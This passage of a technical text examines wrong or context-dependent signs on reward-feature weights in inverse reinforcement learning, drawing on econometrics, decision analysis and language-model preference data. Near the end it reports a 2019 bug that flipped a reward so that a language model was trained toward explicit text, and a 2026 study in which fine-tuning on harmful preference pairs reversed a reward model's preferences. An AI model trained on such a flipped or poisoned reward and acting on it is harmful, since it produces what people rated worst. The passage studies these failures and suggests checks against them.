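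A wrong sign can also do harm when v* is zero. For example, under weights of (0.3, −0.7), the policy of the demonstrator at (9, 1) from the discussion of ties is worth 2.0, more than any other. MWAL ended near (8.89, 2.19), which is worth only about 1.13, because the assumed sign makes extra clearance count as an improvement and gaining it barely lowers the first feature. A learner that matched the demonstrator's features would also have achieved 2.0.

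### Two readings of a positive guaranteed gain

A positive v* means that no admissible reward makes the demonstrator optimal, so the demonstrator is suboptimal, an assumed sign is wrong, or both. Switching from E to B gains 2 if the owners' weights are (0.5, 0.5) and loses 2 if they are (−0.5, −0.5), and E's behaviour is the same in both cases.

The evidence for a wrong sign is strongest when the learner expects to improve most. A large v* means that, if the signs are right, the demonstrator fell far short, and people who do a job regularly seldom do it that badly. Suppose a designer is 99% sure of the signs and thinks a demonstrator would behave like E 2% of the time if the signs are right and 90% of the time if both are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the designer should be only about 69% sure after watching E. B is still better in expectation, but if the weights are either (0.5, 0.5) or (−0.5,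 −0.5), its expected gain is 0.75, well below the guaranteed 2.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). Without assumptions about the planner, every reward fits every policy, since the planner might ignore the reward.

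One alternative explanation is always available. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so someone who pursues R skilfully behaves exactly like someone who pursues −R and gets everything backwards. For the robot, a demonstrator who picks the best policy under (−0.5, −0.5) follows E, and so does one who picks the worst under (0.5, 0.5).

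When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. A contrived programming language could break the tie, but they argue that reasonable languages would not. Some absurd explanations, such as that a person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, are simpler than a realistic one, which has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies.

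Watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help either, since the reversed pair gives the same predictions as the original in every environment. More environments do help with ordinary ambiguity about the weights, for instance between (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.7, −0.3), because an optimal demonstrator with different options would reveal more about the trade-off.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate opposite rewards with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and reason from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and reason from his manner that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and Alice acts rationally in both stories. An observer could tell them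 apart by reading the decision procedure in her head, if that were possible, or by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards. But inferring her reward from her other choices again requires assumptions about how rational she is.

They call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot supply them. A known sign is one such assumption. It rules out the reversed reward, so the learner can conclude that E is a bad way to deliver parcels, but the demonstrations cannot then confirm the sign. The designer can still test a sign by asking someone to choose between two outcomes that differ in a single feature. This test also assumes that people choose what they prefer, but that is a much weaker assumption than that they drive a robot well.

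### A driver who meant to crash

The two approaches respond in opposite ways to a demonstrator who does something that looks bad. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. From that demonstration, the learner gave collisions a reward weight of +0.234, and the resulting policy averaged 0.133 on the collision feature, compared with 0.117 in the demonstration. When the researcher drove carefully instead, the weight was −0.077 and there were almost no collisions.

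With the sign fixed, the learner treats a driver who hits cars on purpose as an incompetent one. Syed and Schapire's bad demonstrator tried to hit cars, and MWAL eliminated the collisions. Most people would prefer MWAL's result on a public road. If the driver were testing bumpers, feature matching would be right, because MWAL would remove the collisions the test requires. The demonstrations are the same in both situations, so choosing a method means deciding whether to trust the demonstrator or the designer.

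Abbeel and Ng's results also show why it's risky to infer signs from the learned weights. A third driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, colliding with any in the way. The learned weight on collisions was +0.009, although this driver neither wanted nor avoided them. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

### Listing a doubtful feature twice

Syed and Schapire's advice to list a doubtful feature together with its negative rules out any guaranteed improvement over the expert, even when only one feature is in doubt. If that feature is clearance, the learner loses on minus clearance whatever it gains on clearance, so v* can't be above zero.

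With clearance listed twice and E as the demonstrator, LPAL's program becomes: maximize z, subject to

μ₁ − 4 ≥ z, μ₂ − 5 ≥ z and 5 − μ₂ ≥ z

and to the limits on what the robot can attain. The best z is zero, which requires a clearance total μ₂ of exactly 5 and a parcel total μ₁ of at least 4. Copying E meets these conditions, and so does a policy that delivers many more parcels at the same clearance, but nothing in the program favours the better one. The doubt about clearance has removed the incentive to improve on parcels, whose sign nobody doubts.

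The wrong sign does less harm to MWAL. Its weight on parcels never reaches zero, so its best replies are always A, B or C. Any mixture of these with a clearance total of 5 has a parcel total between about 6.4 and 7.2, compared with 4 for E.

LPAL needs a second step, which Syed and Schapire don't describe but which is easy to work out for the robot. Hold every doubtful feature at the demonstrator's level, then maximize the smallest gain on the rest. With clearance fixed at 5, the edge from A to B limits the parcel total to (51 − 3 × 5)/5 = 7.2. The policy that reaches this limit follows A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6:

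0.4 × (9, 2) + 0.6 × (6, 7) = (7.2, 5)

It beats E by 3.2 times the weight on parcels, whether clearance is good or bad. The table compares it with following B and with copying the demonstrator. Each entry is the change in true value relative to E.

| True weights | Follow B | Hold clearance at 5 | Copy E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| (0.3, −0.7) | −0.8 | 0.96 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −2 | −1.6 | 0 |

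If the signs were right, the precaution loses 0.4. It gives no protection when the sign of parcels is wrong too, as in the last row. It also fixes clearance at the demonstrator's level, which is poor if the demonstrator was careless about it. With many doubtful features, there may be little room to improve the others.

### Wrong-signed coefficients in economics

Economists often fit a weighted sum to data and find that a coefficient has the opposite sign from the one they expected. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, collects forty examples of misleading results, most of them wrong signs, and calls such a sign a "friendly message" that something needs investigating. The sign can serve as a test of the whole model, but only if the researcher hasn't forced it. If it is significantly wrong, there is a fault in the theory, the data, the method of estimation or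 the researcher's interpretation, though the test doesn't show which.

Some of Kennedy's examples are coding errors. A regression of spending on consumer confidence can give a negative coefficient that looks wrong to a researcher who doesn't realise that low numbers on the index mean high confidence. Kennedy also mentions economists who spent a seminar explaining a wrong sign, then found that their software had reversed the coding of the outcome. A designer who recodes reward features by hand can make the same mistake.

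In other examples, a coefficient with an unexpected sign is correct. A house with a family room usually sells for more, but a regression that includes total floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms may give family rooms a negative coefficient, because with total area fixed, a family room leaves less space for other rooms. The correct sign of a feature therefore depends on which other features are included, and a designer who adds floor area to a reward may have to reverse the sign of family rooms.

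For reward learning, the most important cause of a wrong sign is a missing feature. One study that Kennedy describes surveyed women about smoking, traced them 20 years later, and found that the smokers were more likely to be alive. The non-smokers were mostly older, and adding age as a variable resolved the problem.

The same thing could explain the robot's apparent weight of −0.7 on clearance. Perhaps people in the building do like the robot to keep its distance and only want it close when it hands over a parcel. Suppose the true weights are 0.3 on parcels, 0.3 on clearance and 0.4 on handovers, and that moving from E to B raises clearance by 2 and cuts handovers by 5. Each extra unit of clearance then costs 2.5 handovers. A model without handovers attributes this cost to clearance, which gets a coefficient of

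0.3 − 0.4 × 2.5 = −0.7

B is 0.8 worse than E even though the designer's sign for clearance was right, because the designer left out a feature. If the robot can't hand over parcels without giving up clearance, the weight of −0.7 is better for choosing a policy. If the robot could keep clear of people except during handovers, it would be better to add the missing feature and keep the positive sign.

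Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, found a missing feature by investigating coefficients with the wrong sign. They modelled how 11,810 American households in 172 markets chose between an aerial, basic cable, premium cable and satellite television. As in reward learning from choices, each option's score was a weighted sum of its features. Price had a positive coefficient for three of the five income groups, which together included most of the households, implying that they preferred higher prices. The number of cable channels had a negative coefficient.

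The missing feature was quality, since better programming costs more and attracts more customers. Petrin and Train had no measure of quality, so they predicted each cable price from the service's known features and the same company's prices in other markets. They then added the unexplained part of the price, which probably reflected unmeasured quality, to the model as an extra variable. The price coefficient became significantly negative for every group, at about −0.10 for the poorest and about 30% smaller in magnitude for the richest. The coefficient on cable channels became positive.

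If the price coefficient had been constrained to zero or below, the fit would probably have put it at or near zero for the three groups, as if these households didn't care what they paid. A coefficient near zero looks more plausible than a positive one, so perhaps nobody would have looked for the missing variable, and the estimate would still have been far from −0.07 or −0.10. Researchers disagree about whether prices in other markets are a legitimate source of information for the correction, but a second method of correction gave similar results.

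### Whether to force the sign

Transport researchers have argued over this choice. They estimate how much travellers would pay to save an hour by dividing the coefficient on travel time by the coefficient on cost. Many of their models give each traveller a separate time coefficient, drawn from a distribution whose shape the researcher chooses. A normal distribution is unbounded, so it always gives some travellers a positive coefficient, which means they would pay for a longer trip. A lognormal distribution can rule this out.

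Hensher (2006), in *The Signs of the Times*, considers imposing one sign on the whole distribution. He writes that a change of sign often makes little behavioural sense for journeys people have to make, and he attributes these changes partly to the distributions researchers choose. However, he acknowledges growing evidence that people enjoy some amounts of travel.

Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005), in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models*, accept that in the standard economic model of how people divide their time, the value of saving travel time can be zero but never negative. They still oppose a fixed limit at zero on the travel-time coefficient, because a positive coefficient can come from something the model leaves out, such as a walk through a park that is longer but nicer than the direct route, or work that a commuter does on the train. A fixed limit would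 hide these effects, but a distribution with no limit may produce positive coefficients that only reflect its shape. They recommend a distribution with limits at both ends, estimated from the data.

The test used simulated choices between air, car and rail, based on 4,306 real trips in the Toronto–Montreal corridor. No simulated traveller had a positive time coefficient, and 16.5% had a coefficient of zero. The last two columns give the value of an hour saved, in Canadian dollars.

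| Distribution of time coefficients | Travellers with a positive coefficient | Mean value | Range of the middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0% | 70 | 0 to 192 |
| Normal, no limits | 12% | 109 | −76 to 293 |
| Lognormal, limit fixed at zero | 0% | 120 | 7 to 590 |
| Limits estimated from the data | 0% | 101 | 1 to 187 |

The normal distribution fitted the choices best but gave 12% of travellers a preference that none of them had. So a wrong sign can be an artefact, which supports Hensher's position. The lognormal imposed the correct sign, and its errors came from its long tail. When Hess and colleagues estimated the limits from the data, the limit nearest zero came out so close to zero that they fixed it there, so the data had in effect supplied the sign. The simulation left out no features, so it didn't test their main argument against a fixed limit, which is that fixing the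 limit hides missing features.

A weight can also get the wrong sign by chance when two features nearly always move together and the sample is too small to separate their effects. Kennedy gives the example of coffee and tea prices in a model of coffee demand, and recommends adding information from outside the data, which is what a sign constraint does. The constraint therefore helps when the wrong sign comes from too little data and does harm when it comes from a missing feature. A designer can often tell which by collecting more data, since that reduces noise but not the effect of a missing feature.

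### Hard limits and soft priors

A hard constraint rules out a negative weight regardless of the evidence, while a soft prior only treats one as unlikely, so enough data can overturn it. Suppose a designer's prior for a weight is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, which gives about a 2% chance that the weight is negative. The true weight is −0.5, and each observation of it has an error with standard deviation 1. If the observations average −0.5, the posterior mean reaches zero after 16 observations and −0.25 after 48. Non-negative least squares, which applies the hard constraint, would typically return zero at any sample size.

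An estimate stuck at zero can also distort the other weights. Take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.4 and true weights of (0.3, −0.7). With plenty of data, a non-negative fit sets the second weight to zero and the first to 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.02. The first feature then looks almost irrelevant, although its assumed sign was right. In Lichtenberg and Şimşek's simulations where half the true weights were negative, the non-negative Lasso did worse than STEW, which can give negative weights.

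Doubt about a sign can change which policy is best even when there is no data to fit. Suppose the owners' weights on parcels and clearance both have size 0.5, and the designer is 80% sure that clearance is good. A policy's value is linear in the weights, so its expected value depends only on the average weights. These are 0.5 for parcels and 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 for clearance, so A and B both have an expected value of 5.1. A designer who is less than 80% sure does better on average with A, but a sign constraint with E as the demonstrator always leads to B.

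The hard constraint has the advantage of making the guarantee possible. If every weight has some chance of being negative, no policy is certain to beat the demonstrator, and v* must be replaced by an average or a probability. A designer can use hard constraints for signs that are beyond doubt, such as the negative sign on collisions for a car on a public road, and softer treatment for the rest.

### A reward with its sign reversed

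A programming error can flip the sign of an entire reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained language models to write text that people rated highly, for example for its positive sentiment. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This usually produces incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that keeps the model's output close to natural language. As a result, the model kept writing fluently while being trained towards the lowest possible ratings.

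The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when continuing an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

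This differs from a single wrong sign because every preference was reversed, as if the robot's weights had changed from (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, −0.5). The learner then seeks the worst behaviour available, which is easy to notice once someone looks. When only one sign among many is wrong, the learner does well on most features and badly on one, and the fault may go unnoticed for much longer.

Training data can also reverse the preferences of a reward model, a network that scores text according to human preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers further trained a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain. Its preferences also reversed in seven other domains, and more completely than when they used the same pairs to train the language model it was built from.

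A designer who knows the signs can easily test for both kinds of reversal by scoring a few pairs of outputs in which one is better on every feature and checking that the better one scores higher. The test has to use the exact quantity that training maximizes, because in the 2019 case the human ratings were sound and the error was in the code that used them.

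## When the sign depends on context

Sometimes neither sign is right for a feature's weight, because more of the feature helps in some situations and hurts in others. For example, if people want a robot to keep its distance except at hand-overs, either sign for the clearance weight will be wrong part of the time.

### Four reasons a feature has no fixed sign

In the table, φ is the feature and w, a and b are weights of at least zero.

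| Reason | Reward | Features with fixed signs | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal level | −w(φ − c)² | −(φ − c)² | The ideal level c |
| Interaction | aφ in corridors, −bφ at hand-overs | φ in corridors, −φ at hand-overs | Which situation the robot is in |
| Satiation | aφ until the running total reaches c, then −bφ | φ before that point, −φ after it | The limit c and the running total |
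| Disagreement | aφ for one person, −bφ for another | φ for the first person, −φ for the second | Whom the robot is serving |

Decision researchers call preferences over speed single-peaked if faster is better up to some speed c and worse beyond it. The designer can then replace speed with closeness to c, where more is always better. In *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data*, Minoungou, Mousseau and colleagues (2021) recode such features similarly. If the acceptable values form an interval, they measure the distance from its middle and treat a smaller distance as better.

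The designer has to recode the feature at each step, before summing over steps. Suppose the ideal speed is 0.5 and γ = 0.9. A car that picks a speed of 0 or 1 by coin toss at each step has an expected discounted speed total of 5, the same as a car that always drives at 0.5. On the recoded feature, the coin-tossing car scores −2.5 and the steady car scores 0.

A designer who doesn't know c can expand the square:

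−w(φ − c)² = 2wc·φ + w·(−φ²) − wc²

The last term is the same at every step, so it doesn't affect comparisons in a task that never ends. Speed can't be negative, so neither can c, and the weights on φ and −φ² are both at least zero. The designer can list these two features and learn c from the data. But the signs guarantee a gain only for a policy with a higher average speed and a lower average squared speed than the demonstrator, which requires its speed to vary less.

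An interaction is easier to handle if the robot can distinguish a corridor from a hand-over. The designer splits clearance into two features, one that is zero during hand-overs and one that is zero in corridors, and gives their weights opposite signs.

Rewards that satiate require the state to include some memory. If the robot reminds people about waiting parcels, the first few reminders of the day are useful and the rest are a nuisance. The reward for a reminder depends on how many came before it, which can't be determined from the robot's current position, so the designer has to add a counter to the state and split reminders into early and late ones. With a limit of five, the counter runs from 0 to 5, so the decision process has six times as many states.

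If people disagree, splitting the feature works only when the robot serves them one at a time, because the split can then treat the person as part of the situation. If two people share a corridor, and one wants the robot to keep away while the other enjoys its company, any change in clearance makes one of them worse off. The split list contains both φ and −φ for the same moments, so the guaranteed gain is zero, and someone has to decide how much each person's preference counts.

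### Splitting clearance

Suppose the clearance totals of the robot's four policies divide as follows.

| Policy | Parcels on time | Clearance in corridors | Clearance at hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| E (demonstrator) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With clearance pooled, B gains 2 over E on both features, which guarantees a gain of 2 in value. If people want the robot close at hand-overs, the designer has to reverse the sign of the last column. B's changes relative to E are then +2, +1 and −1, so B no longer dominates E. With weights p, q and r on parcels, corridor clearance and hand-over closeness, switching from E to B changes the value by 2p + q − r. This is negative when r is large enough, for example −0.3 at (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

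No mixture of the other policies guarantees a gain either. Under weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5), B, C and E are all worth 0.5 and A is worth 0, so E is optimal for an admissible reward and v* is zero. The guaranteed gain of 2 arose only because the designer had pooled two kinds of clearance that people value in opposite ways.

Pooling can also hide a real improvement. Suppose an engineer adds a policy D that delivers 6 parcels, keeps a corridor clearance of 4 and comes closer at hand-overs, with a clearance of 1. Its pooled clearance is 5, the same as E's, so a learner with pooled features finds no guaranteed gain in D and still prefers B. With the split features, D improves on E by 2, 1 and 1, which guarantees a gain of 1.

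Splitting a feature can weaken the guarantee even when both parts keep the same sign. If more clearance were good everywhere, B's gains on the split list would be 2, 1 and 1, and the guaranteed gain would fall from 2 to 1. If a policy gains g on a feature and the designer splits that feature into m parts, the smallest gain on any part is at most g/m. Some of this drop is only a matter of scale, since each part has a smaller total than the whole. But a policy can also gain on the total while losing on one part, and then splitting removes the guarantee. As long as the signs stay the same, splitting never creates a guarantee, because a policy that gains on every part also gains on the total. A cautious designer who splits every feature by every situation approaches one feature per state–action pair, where no policy dominates another.

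### Right on average

A designer might keep one pooled feature and give it the sign that is right on average. Suppose a unit of clearance is worth 0.3 in a corridor and −0.7 at a hand-over, and let h be the share of the robot's steps that it spends on hand-overs. The average worth of a unit is

0.3(1 − h) − 0.7h = 0.3 − h

If the demonstrator spends 10% of its steps on hand-overs, the average is 0.2, and a positive sign looks right. But the learner is also rewarded for delivering more parcels. If this raises the share of hand-overs to 40%, the average falls to −0.1, and the sign that was correct for the demonstrator's behaviour is wrong for the learner's.

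The average can mislead even if the share of hand-overs stays at 10%. In a narrow corridor, the walls fix the robot's clearance from people except at hand-overs, when each extra unit of clearance lowers the reward by 0.7. The positive average comes entirely from steps where the robot cannot change its clearance. To set a sign, the designer needs to know how the feature affects the reward in situations where the learner can change it, and demonstrations may contain few of them.

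### Weights that vary with the context

Another option is to keep the features as they are and let the weights vary. Belogolovsky and colleagues did this in 2019 with contextual inverse reinforcement learning. A context is a list of facts that stay fixed during a run, such as a patient's age and weight. In their linear version, the weight on feature i in context c is

wᵢ(c) = c₁W₁ᵢ + … + c_dW_dᵢ

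The learner has to find the table W, which has one row for each of the d context variables and one column for each of the k features. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the products cⱼμᵢ, with the entries of W as weights, so the method amounts to using dk features, one for each pair of context variable and original feature. If a column of W has both positive and negative entries, the sign of that feature's weight changes with the context.

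Belogolovsky and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts optimally in each context. The learner therefore adjusts W to reduce the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy, averaged over contexts. They prove that this average is convex in W, so the adjustments don't get stuck at a poor local solution.

They tried two sets of possible tables, a ball and the set of tables whose entries meet Syed and Schapire's conditions for admissible weights. The second version needs a number of steps that grows with log(dk) instead of dk, and it learned faster in a driving simulator where the context determined whether speed or safety mattered more. But Belogolovsky and colleagues also assume in their theory that the context variables are non-negative, which makes every weight at least zero in every context. The context can therefore change how much a feature matters but can't reverse its sign.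 They dropped this version before their medical experiments because it limits the policies the learner can represent.

Those experiments used hospital records of 14,591 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The context had seven entries, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The learner predicted which of five dose levels of a blood-pressure drug the doctors chose every four hours. On patients outside the training data, a neural network that mapped context to weights matched the doctors 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for behavioural cloning and 45.2% for a linear mapping. The linear mapping had about 35,000 weights and could reverse any sign, so the ability to reverse signs was not enough for accurate prediction. Predicting doctors' choices also doesn't show that the learned signs are the ones doctors have in mind, or that the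 treatment was good.

This approach doesn't directly suit the robot's problem, because the robot goes from corridors to hand-overs within a single run, and a situation that changes during the run has to be part of the state. Adding it to the state increases computing time. On a 12-cell grid, Belogolovsky and colleagues found that when the context was part of the state, each round took longer as the number of contexts grew, while the time their own method took stayed the same.

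### Teaching a robot what distance means

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) observe in *Context Matters* that context often changes how much a feature matters while the person's underlying preference stays the same. A robot arm should stay away from a hot stove, but its distance from a cold one makes no difference. They replace each feature with a calibrated feature, a neural network that takes the feature's original value and the whole state and returns a new value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these new values, with weights that don't depend on context.

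To train the network, a person looks at two states and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or that there is no difference. Shown one state with a full cup held near a laptop and another with an empty cup there, the person would pick the one with the empty cup. The robot learns how much laptops matter compared with stoves in a later step, from ordinary choices between states.

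Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested calibrated features on a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features, and the state had 23 numbers, two of which affected the features, such as the stove's heat and the cup's fullness. The robot was not told which two. It asked 100 questions when the context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The rival method learned a shared representation from up to 50 different reward functions with the same number of questions. When only 5 to 10 further choices were available for learning a new reward, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate than the rival method, and they needed about a tenth as many choices to reach the same accuracy. The calibration method sometimes failed to learn that a feature didn't matter at all, for instance when the stove was off.

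The experiments covered changes in a feature's importance but not reversals of its sign. In principle, the same questions could teach a reversal. If people judged that the robot respects their personal space better when it stays back in a corridor and comes close at a hand-over, the network could learn a feature for which higher values are always better, and the designer could fix its sign as usual. In effect, people would recode the feature by answering questions instead of writing a formula.

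People can also teach a recoded feature by moving the robot. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) ask a person to guide the arm from a state where a feature is high to one where it is low, with the feature's value decreasing throughout. They call this a feature trace. A trace of ten states gives 45 ordered pairs, because every state ranks above all the later ones. If a feature has an ideal distance, a person could start there and move outwards in one trace and inwards in another.

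In a study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 12 participants each taught a robot how a utensil's sharpness and a stove's heat should affect the distance it keeps, and their preferences differed. Participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 questions. For distance from a person, six participants shared a general pattern, while the other six described five variations. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had their own version. A designer who assumed one pattern for everybody would have been at least partly wrong for about half of the participants.

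### Inferring the direction from past decisions

Researchers in multi-criteria decision making study how people rate options with several features, such as loan applicants or suppliers. Many of their methods give each option a score

U = u₁(x₁) + … + u_k(x_k)

where xᵢ is the option's value on feature i and each uᵢ is a function made of straight segments. The slope of a segment plays the part of a weight over that range of values. The usual assumption that each uᵢ never falls is a known sign for every segment. According to *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025), some researchers have recently extended one family of these methods to functions that can fall as well as rise.

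Li, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024), in *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences*, drop the constraint on the slopes. A person sorts example options into categories one at a time, and the algorithm chooses the next example by how uncertain its category still is. To keep the functions from bending to fit every quirk in the answers, Li and colleagues look for those whose slopes change least from one segment to the next, among the functions that fit the answers as well as possible. They also point out that allowing functions to fall removes some, but not all, of the apparent contradictions in people's answers. An analyst who fixes the signs may therefore treat answers as careless when the person actually prefers an intermediate level.

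Minoungou and colleagues use an algorithm that directly infers each feature's type, meaning whether more is better, less is better, a middle range is best or a middle range is worst. Their model classes some values of each feature as approved, and rates an option as good if the features on which it has approved values have enough total weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in an admissible reward.

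In simulations with 200 sorted examples and four to nine features, the learned models sorted new examples correctly about 93% of the time. But with nine features, the algorithm identified the right type only 55% of the time when one feature's type was unknown, and 35% of the time when four were unknown. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The algorithm identified the right type for 78% of features with large weights and 44% of those with small weights. A model can therefore predict people's judgements well and still get the direction of a feature's effect wrong.

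Minoungou and colleagues used eight indicators, including blood glucose, to predict whether each of 898 patients belonged to a healthier or less healthy group, based on doctors' scores of their fitness for surgery. Both high and low glucose are dangerous, so the researchers expected the algorithm to find an ideal range. Instead, it learned a model that treated lower glucose as better and every level below 1.18 grams per litre as acceptable. This model fitted 99.4% of the patients.

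All the patients with glucose above 1.2 were in the less healthy group, but many with low glucose were in the healthier one. Minoungou and colleagues first removed the 97 patients in the less healthy group whose glucose was normal, which did not change the result. When they then removed the 177 patients in the healthier group whose glucose was low, the algorithm found an ideal range, from 0.93 to 1.18. They could choose which patients to remove only because they already knew what the algorithm should find.

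The rule "lower glucose is better" predicted the doctors' scores almost perfectly. But a learner that treated this as a known sign when choosing treatments could push glucose too low, because the records contained little evidence that very low levels are harmful.

### Reversals in human feedback on language models

Developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the effect of an answer's features on those choices can also change sign. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined seven datasets of such choices. For each dataset, they trained a small network to represent the difference between two answers using about four of 32 features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for the answer's length.

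For each collection, a language model compared 10,000 random pairs of answers on a set of general features, judging which answer showed more of each one. Some features helped in one collection and hurt in another.

| Feature of an answer | Preferred | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
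| An informal tone | LMArena | PRISM |

LMArena collects votes from users of a public website for comparing models, and HH-RLHF comes from annotators who judged how helpful and harmless an assistant was. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations in which people were asked to discuss their values. Developers often combine several such datasets. If the effects of jokes cancel out in the combined data, a model with one weight for jokes will learn a weight near zero, which suits neither Reddit users nor HH-RLHF's annotators.

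The comparison doesn't show why the signs differ, because the collections differ in their people, prompts, instructions and answers. PRISM's results look more like a preference for an ideal level of opinion. Asserting a definite opinion on a controversial topic lowered an answer's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, and declining to express any view lowered it by 14.

Disagreement is easier to isolate in Community Alignment, where the data identify each annotator. Movva and colleagues let each annotator's weight vary around the average according to a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. If the average weight is m, the share of people with a positive weight is Φ(m/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Annotators differed most on writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, where τ was 0.42, almost twice as large as for any other feature. Most disliked paragraphs,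 but an estimated 18% preferred them. Together, τ and this share imply an average weight of about −0.38. Constraining the weight to be negative would therefore match the average but give the wrong sign for the estimated 18% who preferred paragraphs.

Movva and colleagues then gave each annotator a separate weight on this feature, starting from the average weight and updating it with up to 16 of the person's conversations. This improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%, a small gain, though it came from a single feature. The method also let the researchers avoid personalizing political features, which could lead a model to tell people only what they want to hear.

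Another reversal probably comes from the prompts. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model that learned a negative weight from these prompts could wrongly penalise the same content when someone asks about the environment.

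A reward model that takes the prompt as input can, in principle, score a joke or a remark about sustainability differently in each conversation, without anyone splitting the feature. There is little direct evidence of how well this works. Movva and colleagues trained such a model and compared it with a fixed weighted sum of their features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the reward model scored 0.766 on average and the weighted sum 0.672. The gap may come partly from weights that change with the prompt and partly from qualities of the answers that the features miss. Adding the prompt to a simpler predictor didn't improve accuracy, which Movva and colleagues suggest is because the answers usually make clear what the person asked.

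Some reward models are designed so that a feature's sign cannot reverse. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the researchers sort a model's features into positive and negative by how they correlate with people's preferences on one benchmark. Each feature gets one overall sign, which may not hold for other people or prompts. A model with non-negative weights, such as those drawn from VRM's Dirichlet prior, could change the sizes of its weights from prompt to prompt but never their signs.

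A designer can supply a sign for some situations only, as with refusals, which are good when the request is harmful and bad when it is harmless. On LMArena, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues confirmed that the strongest examples of this effect were pairs in which one answer rightly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. They reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and the changes in its other scores were within the margin of error. The reversed pairs taught the model that refusing toxic requests is good, while the rest of the data kept the voters' judgements.
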